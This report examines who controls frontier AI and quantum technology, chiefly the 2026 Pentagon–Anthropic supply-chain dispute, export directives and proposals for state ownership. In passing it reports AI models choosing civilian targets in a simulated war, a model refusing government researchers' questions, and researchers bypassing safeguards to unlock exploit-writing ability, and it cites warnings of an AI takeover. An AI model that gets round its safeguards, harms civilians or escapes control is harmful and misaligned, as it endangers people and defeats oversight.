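# Political control of advanced AI and quantum technologies, and the case for democratic oversight

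## What advanced AI and quantum technologies could give a government

The debate over political control of advanced AI and quantum technologies centers on what could go wrong if the people who govern a country also control its most powerful technology. Rulers have held dangerous technology before, most notably nuclear weapons, but they have always depended on many other people, from missile crews to tax clerks, who could hesitate, leak information or refuse. AI could do much of those people's work, and quantum technology could expose secrets that a government's rivals and citizens believe are safe.

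Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at much intellectual work. The term includes systems that engineers expect but have not yet built, so much of the argument about it is conditional. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The executive is the branch of government, led by a president or prime minister, that carries out the law and commands the armed forces. People who run AI companies are also called executives, so this report calls them "company heads". Democratic oversight is the power of voters, legislatures, courts and independent bodies to see, question, limit and reverse what officials do. Power concentration means that very few people can decide important matters without the consent of others. A strong government need not involve it, since a state can tax heavily and keep a large army while parliament and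 the courts still bind its leaders.

### What a state could do with them

A government that wants more investigators, analysts or programmers has to recruit, train and pay them, which takes years. Once an AI model can do the job, its owner can run ten thousand copies for the price of the chips and electricity. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gets more than three days of research output from its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for every day its human researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People at the company still decide what needs doing. This would matter in a ministry too, because officials who choose the tasks can still object or refuse.

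States also collect far more tax returns, intercepted messages, camera footage and travel records than their staff can read. This limit has protected most people from close attention, and an AI system that reads everything removes that protection without any change in the law. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance among the catastrophes that AI could cause.

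Advanced AI can already find software flaws that a government could exploit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the company limits the model to approved security customers. An intelligence service that finds such a flaw before the browser's maker does can keep it secret so that it isn't fixed, and use it to break into computers. AI could also pick targets, steer drones and speed up weapons design, each of which would reduce the number of soldiers and engineers whose cooperation a commander needs.

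Quantum technology, which exploits the behaviour of matter at the scale of atoms and single particles, offers a narrower set of capabilities. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of the two. For certain problems, a program can arrange these combinations so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and the right one becomes likely. The best-known application is codebreaking. Much of the encryption in common use relies on arithmetic that a large enough quantum computer could reverse. Because molecules obey quantum rules, a quantum computer could also model some that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. This could help in developing drugs, fuels and military materials.

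Quantum sensors, which work without a quantum computer, use atoms to measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. They could let an aircraft or a submarine navigate while an enemy jams satellite signals, or help surveyors find a tunnel. Quantum technologies would not replace a police force, and their main benefit to a government would be information, often gathered without anyone knowing.

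### Frontier models in late 2026

Private companies build the frontier models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in the Hindi press, counts 12 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing the year's total to 44. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as released between 9 and 17 November. Customers cannot download any of these, and instead send requests to a service that the company runs or licenses, on the company's terms. Anthropic also decides, for now, who may use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It offers Mythos mainly to organisations that pass its own verification.

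It is harder to establish how good the models are. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI that assists Anthropic's researchers, including unreleased models. Its overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with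 a notice that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders, including legislators, therefore cannot properly check the work from the public version.

OpenAI's own measurements are more modest. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

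The models do worst at judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's tests of public models. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work widens every month. However, his data come from OpenAI and Google, with little or nothing from Anthropic, whose models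 showed the acceleration METR found.

Even a mathematical claim can leave outsiders unsure. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. Later that month, thezvi treated it as settled in *AI #196* and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

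AI models are strongest on work that a machine can check, such as proofs. Governments can quickly test whether a software flaw is real or whether a face matches a passport photograph, but not whether a law is wise. If this pattern lasts, tools for coercion may improve sooner than tools for giving governments good advice.

### Abuse, error and the loss of correction

Deliberate abuse occurs when officials use the technology against the people they are supposed to serve, as when an interior minister has an AI system read the whole country's messages and list the government's critics. Its extreme form is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes the state using AI in place of human supporters. Error is harm that nobody intended, as when an air force bombs a school because a targeting model marked it as a barracks. Loss of the means of correction occurs when a country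 no longer has ways to discover and reverse what has gone wrong. For example, a ruling party might use AI to protect itself so thoroughly that no election, court or strike could remove it.

Researchers classify AI risks somewhat differently. Grey and Segerie sort them by cause, distinguishing misuse by people (including nation states) from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and from systemic risks such as power concentration, which can build up without any one party being responsible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat organisational failure as a separate pathway, which involves unsafe decisions to deploy a system and responsibility split among too many people. Error, as used here, includes both machine faults and carelessness within ministries.

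*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a recent test in which the evaluation firm Vals put leading models through simulated combat. The models chose targets that included ambulances, civilians and a school that exists in Iran. In a real war, an officer might overrule such a choice if the chain of command still gave them the time and authority to do so.

Governments delegate all the time and usually lose nothing by it, so loss of the means of correction needs a closer definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. According to the paper, whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the parts must also fit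 the goals of the whole.

The scheme also applies fairly well to a country. Elections reset the goals, a free press and honest statistics provide much of the sensing, and courts and legislatures can intervene. The fit between parts and whole depends on whether soldiers and civil servants, or the AI systems that replace them, work towards what voters chose. A country can lose any of these and still have a very efficient government.

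Sienicki and Sienicki call such a loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet this standard, since people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. Grey and Segerie also use recovery to distinguish a catastrophe, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, from an existential risk, which does not. They class a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

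In practice, the harms reinforce one another. Officials who abuse their power have a motive to disable the courts that could punish them, and an error kept secret can go on for years.

### Who could hold control

Officials, company heads or the AI systems themselves could be in control. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to whoever has it. One group can therefore be in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

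Officials control the law, the police and the public budget, while company heads control the models and have most of the knowledge about them. Details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, says that "basically six" people are determining the future for eight billion others, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). AI systems would be in control if people kept their offices but could no longer direct or replace the systems doing the work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against such a "handover" of society to AI, Common Dreams reported.

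Limiting any one of these controllers can strengthen another. DT Next's column *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026) describes a hypothetical early Cold War in which the heads of Lockheed, Boeing and two other arms makers controlled the nuclear arsenal instead of the elected government. The comparison makes private control look absurd. The obvious remedy is government control, but a government that takes over frontier models can also use them to read messages or pick targets. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* adds that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, so that a campaign to curb AI could leave officials with more power. Conversely, if a legislature restrains only the state, a ministry that may not build its own model has to buy one on a company's terms.

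Safety engineering involves a similar trade-off. Making an AI system follow instructions more reliably reduces the danger that it will act on its own, but also increases the power of whoever gives the instructions. Engineers could instead train the system to refuse unlawful orders, which would protect citizens from a minister who breaks the law. But someone has to decide in advance which orders the system will treat as unlawful, and at present company employees make that decision.

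People who most fear the executive point out that it alone commands police and armies, and they want courts and legislatures to bind its use of AI before the tools are in place. Others think weak government is the greater danger. Kornbluh wants democratic control to move faster, and in Congress the Democrat Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds). Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) doubts that legislators are up to the job. When asked, ChatGPT could name only one of 650 British MPs who might have the expertise to question the companies, a weak method of counting but a result that is hard to dismiss. President Trump opposes any controls on the technology. The investor Peter Thiel, who has money in AI companies, warned early that fear-driven regulation could do more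 harm than good. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees the AI systems themselves as the pressing danger, and Kornbluh quotes him on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Naam's figures, if they hold, would leave much more time. OpenAI itself wrote in September, in the first edition of *Research acceleration*, that artificial general intelligence "must be democratically governed", but it did not specify which democratic body would govern it or what that body could forbid.

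## How governments gain control over AI companies

Governments seldom have to build a frontier model to gain control of one. In the United States, officials can pressure the companies that own the leading models by acting as their customers, trade regulators, shareholders or, in the extreme case, owners. Each role rests on a different law, so the strength of the checks on officials depends a good deal on which role they choose.

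| Means | Who decides | Legal ground in the US | How fast | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | The head of the agency that buys | Ordinary procurement law | As soon as the agency changes its standard terms | Congress, mainly through the budget; courts seldom |
| Exclusion from contracts | The defence secretary or another agency head | 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Days | A district court under 3252; the appeals court in Washington under 4713 |
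| Export controls | The commerce secretary | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The same day | Courts, within narrow limits |
| Emergency production powers | The president, who usually delegates | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Days | Courts; Congress when it renews the act |
| Share ownership | The administration and the company | An agreement, with money that Congress has provided | Weeks or months | Congress and the other shareholders |
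| Full nationalisation | Congress and the president | A new statute, with compensation for the owners | Months or longer | Courts |

Officials can use the fastest methods of controlling AI companies without anyone else's approval. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened several of them against Anthropic, and court papers describe in unusual detail how each worked.

### The "any lawful use" demand

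Contracts are the mildest way for governments to gain control over AI companies. An agency decides what it wants to buy and on what conditions, and a company that dislikes the conditions can sell to somebody else.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

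The Pentagon had agreed to a usage policy from Anthropic that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of AI to kill without a person making the decision. Both limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

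In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address.

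On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy by ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The order needed no vote in Congress and affected all of the department's AI suppliers at once.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security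 and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access the department wanted.

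### The designations of March 2026

A supply-chain-risk designation bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. The government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

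Agencies treated the posts as orders well before officials had completed the legal paperwork. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it the next day, and the Treasury announced on Monday, 2 March, that it was ending all use. That same Monday, Under Secretary Emil Michael signed the four-page memorandum that contains the government's whole rationale. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March.

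Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, he based this claim on a 4 December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

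If the real-time call happened as Michael describes, it is the most serious item on the list, because no commander wants to phone a supplier during a battle. Anthropic countered the claim about disabling Claude with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this.

Congress had put safeguards into the law to slow such decisions. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and must tell the relevant congressional committees which measures he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any alternatives. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation, he emailed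 Amodei about the latest draft terms: "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under them go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued over Section 3252 in a federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over Section 4713.

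The early rulings diverged. In late March the San Francisco court blocked the government from following through while the case proceeded, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of military AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

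Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that Congress meant covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly and stubbornly about a contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

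The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an "adversary", may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' notes. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" at the end of such a list must also imply malice. The majority instead took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, the company's motives are irrelevant. Anthropic's training affects which tasks Claude will refuse, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

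Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited an agency whose researchers had found that Claude would not answer their questions, and Anthropic's claim that a planned operation would breach its terms. Lin had reviewed similar incidents and found little of substance in them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the military operation, and Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

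The courts differed on what a supply chain risk is because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about free speech, where both applied the same First Amendment to the same events. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had then harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection" between the two. In the majority's view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The timing supports this, since the ultimatum was about that term and the punishment followed the refusal. However, Michael's memorandum lists the company's conduct in the press among the things that raised the risk, and Hegseth accused the company in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Those documents fit better with Lin's view that Anthropic's speech was a reason for the punishment.

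The courts also disagreed about whether the skipped procedures could have changed the outcome. Lin held that they might have. The majority in Washington called the lack of advance notice harmless because hearing from Anthropic beforehand would not have affected Hegseth's decision. Under that test, officials have less reason to hear from a company the more determined they are to act against it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read Section 4713 as requiring malicious intent, just as Section 3252 does. Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

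Both rulings stand for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation and the accompanying agency actions. The Pentagon can use Section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own contracts, although Mondaq points out that a defence contractor may still use Claude for unrelated work. According to Steptoe, as of 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

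Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds in this case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

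### Elected commanders and unwilling suppliers

There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and the Congress that funds the armed forces, and both can lose office over a badly run war, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". If a supplier can use its private terms to decide which missions are possible, it controls part of defence policy. The same would be true of a company whose politics Anthropic's supporters disliked.

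Michael gave a more practical version of the argument on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. He said the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so software they may not use to develop weapons is a risk to that supply chain. But according to the California record, Anthropic's restrictions were narrower than he described by the end of the talks. The company was holding out over autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans, not over weapons development in general.

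A supplier's right to refuse is just as familiar. A chemical company may decline to make nerve gas, and the government then looks for another company or makes its own. Makers often know better than buyers where a product fails, and Amodei gave this as part of the reason for his two limits. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

These principles are compatible as long as the buyer has a choice. The government decides how to fight, the supplier decides whether to take part, and each accepts the consequences of its decision. Lin stressed that the department was free to pick another AI vendor, and by Hegseth's own account there were plenty. She struck down the additional punishment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend. It asks whether a supply chain risk now includes a logistics company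 that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that says it will cut off a customer for not paying.

The question of compulsion is harder when the government has no substitute for a company's model. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If one company had a model far ahead of the others, its refusal would be a veto over part of national defence, and the argument for compulsion would be much stronger than it was in February.

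The effect of Anthropic's restrictions also depends on what the word "lawful" already rules out. If the law forbids every abuse that Anthropic fears, the restrictions are redundant and the Pentagon loses nothing by accepting them. If the law has gaps, the restrictions protect citizens in a way that Congress never voted for, and the company could withdraw them at any time. It would be better for Congress to close the gaps itself. In this dispute, Congress's formal role in the Section 3252 designation was to receive Hegseth's letters.

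### The export directive of June 2026

The government acted even faster through export law, which lets it restrict foreign sales of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Both parties have tried to apply this law to AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and said it would have stifled innovation.

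On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a compulsory directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of its current models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

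The directive was an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice that a company needs a licence for particular dealings. The Commerce Department sends these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the method familiar but the breadth unprecedented, because nobody had needed a licence for access to these models before.

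Another American company prompted the letter, according to public reports. It had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards and gained access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

The letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so on 12 June it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

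The government's first concern was that a model that writes working attack code would be useful to foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown, though critical of much of the letter, accepts that the public record gave this concern a factual basis. Officials may also have felt that they could not wait, because a trick for getting around safeguards can spread online within hours, while writing a proper regulation takes months. The department could also narrow a broad temporary control later. Lutnick relied on two legal authorities, the 2018 act's power to set interim controls on "emerging" technologies and a regulation against exports that risk reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

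Neither ground easily supports the letter. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Anthropic's customers only send requests to a model on the company's servers. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied equally to customers in Canada and Beijing.

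On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it could now supply the model to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, a rival developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer may well have agreed anyway, but the industry had seen the effects of a government order two weeks earlier.

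On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures. The directive had lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn it, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The case was still pending on 30 June, when Mayer Brown published its analysis. Such plaintiffs face an extra obstacle because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. They are left mainly with claims that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute.

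Because the government kept the letter and its reasons private, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or whether the administration was continuing its February quarrel with the company. Just Security reported speculation that the quarrel was the reason, without evidence that this was true. A published order with a stated technical threshold would have let other companies, Congress and the courts judge the matter.

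### Emergency production powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other work. A company head who wilfully disobeys can face a fine or prison. Presidents of both parties have used the act for goods other than weapons, including ventilators in 2020 and baby formula in 2022.

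Joe Biden brought the Defense Production Act into AI policy with his executive order of October 2023, which used it to make companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to go beyond reporting requirements and use the act to compel a company to supply a model on terms it had rejected.

Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on whether the act would allow it. An order to deliver Claude Gov ahead of other customers' work would resemble orders that factories have had to follow for decades. Forcing a company to give up its conditions of sale goes further. Forcing it to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks would go further still, because the company would have to make something it has never sold. The company's lawyers would probably argue that the act covers the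 order of deliveries, not the design of a product, and that training a model involves expression protected by the First Amendment. The government would reply that courts have given it wide latitude under the act in wartime. Even if the company won, it might have to comply for months first.

### Public shareholdings

A government can also gain control of an AI company by buying shares in it. Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the United States might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Trump's supporters were pushing in a similar direction. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* had for months attacked the power of a handful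 of unelected technologists, in language similar to Sanders's.

The idea has a precedent. In August 2025 the administration took a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants Congress had approved for chip factories. The administration needed no new law, and Intel's board agreed to the deal.

The control a government gains from a stake depends on the stake's size and the rights attached to it. A small holding without votes gives the treasury a share of the profits and little else. A seat on the board would let an official see plans and safety reports that the company keeps from the public. With half the votes, the government could block almost any decision and, with the support of a few other shareholders, replace the company's head. Sanders's version would therefore give the government substantial control over companies as well as sharing out the wealth.

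If the treasury secretary votes the public's shares in AI companies, the president gains influence over every company in the portfolio, including any that have refused his requests. An independent fund with its own trustees, like a public pension fund, would be harder to misuse.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that people discover what works in markets because firms can try different things and fail. Once the state owns part of the industry, he argues, officials have to choose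 which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and political judgement replaces trial and error. He would deal with concerns about wealth and risk through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is strongest against partial ownership, where the government would regulate, buy from and profit from the same company. An administration seems unlikely to order an expensive recall of a model whose earnings it had already counted in the budget. His answer is weaker on the worry that markets themselves may leave a few company heads in charge, because few firms can afford to compete in frontier AI.

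### Nationalisation and a single national project

Under full nationalisation, the state would own the AI companies. A single national project would concentrate a country's frontier AI development in one programme that the state runs or directs. Officials could set one up by merging nationalised companies, or by steering chips, contracts and researchers towards a favoured company without buying it.

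American presidents cannot nationalise an industry by decree. Harry Truman tried in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Woodrow Wilson had taken over the railways in December 1917 under a statute. Congress then fixed the owners' compensation and a time limit, and the companies got their lines back in 1920. The contrast matters for AI because it shows that a democracy can take over an industry and later return it, if the legislature writes the return into the law.

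Supporters of a government takeover compare frontier AI to a privately owned nuclear arsenal. If advanced AI becomes that dangerous, private ownership would need a better justification than being the existing arrangement. A company's first duty is to its shareholders, whereas legislators could cut a public programme's budget and inspectors could demand its records. A public programme could also end the domestic commercial race, which pushes each company to release models before its competitors do. It could protect model weights from foreign spies with military security that companies struggle to match.

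Opponents of state power ought to take seriously another argument for formal nationalisation, which is that it would at least force a vote in Congress. Legislators would have to debate it in public, and they could attach conditions. The events of 2026 show that an administration can already gain a good deal of influence over AI companies through posts, private letters and requests, with little involvement from Congress.

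Each benefit is open to doubt, however. A single project might slow down without a domestic rival, or speed up because its directors believed they were racing China. Guarding one site is easier than guarding five, but a spy who got in could steal more. Merging the companies would also remove the comparisons that outsiders now rely on, along with competitors' incentive to check each other's safety claims.

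The main objection to a single state AI project is that it would leave fewer people able to resist the government's power. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with other customers, and it could take the government to court. The head of a state AI programme who refused an order from the president would lose the job. Separate companies also make it safer for people to speak up. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did 149 former judges and a group of former military service secretaries. In a single project, engineers who objected would have no rival employer in the field, and secrecy rules could make it a crime to explain why they had left.

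So the choice depends largely on how Congress would act. Public ownership could be more accountable than control by six company heads if Congress supervised the national project. But if Congress behaved as it did over the March designation, the project would remove the companies as an obstacle to the executive without creating another. The record of 2026 makes this second outcome look more likely, and it would be very difficult to undo, because the people running the project would control the technology that everyone else needed to challenge them.

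### Party control in China

The Chinese state can direct companies it does not own. The Company Law provides for Communist Party branches inside companies and requires companies to provide what the branches need for their activities. In many firms, senior managers are party members and are personally subject to party discipline. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and gives them no procedure for refusing.

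The Chinese state also gains control by buying shares, and a very small stake can be enough. In 2021 an investment vehicle of several state bodies bought 1% of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Lawyers call such a stake a "golden share" because it carries rights out of proportion to its size. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must also register their algorithms with the internet regulator, and many must pass a security assessment before they launch.

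Chinese AI companies have some bargaining power. The Communist Party wants them to compete with American ones, and local governments court them for jobs and tax revenue. But the companies have no dependable way to contest a decision once the leadership has made it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks, authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his finance company Ant Group. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months, and Ant restructured its business as the regulators wanted.

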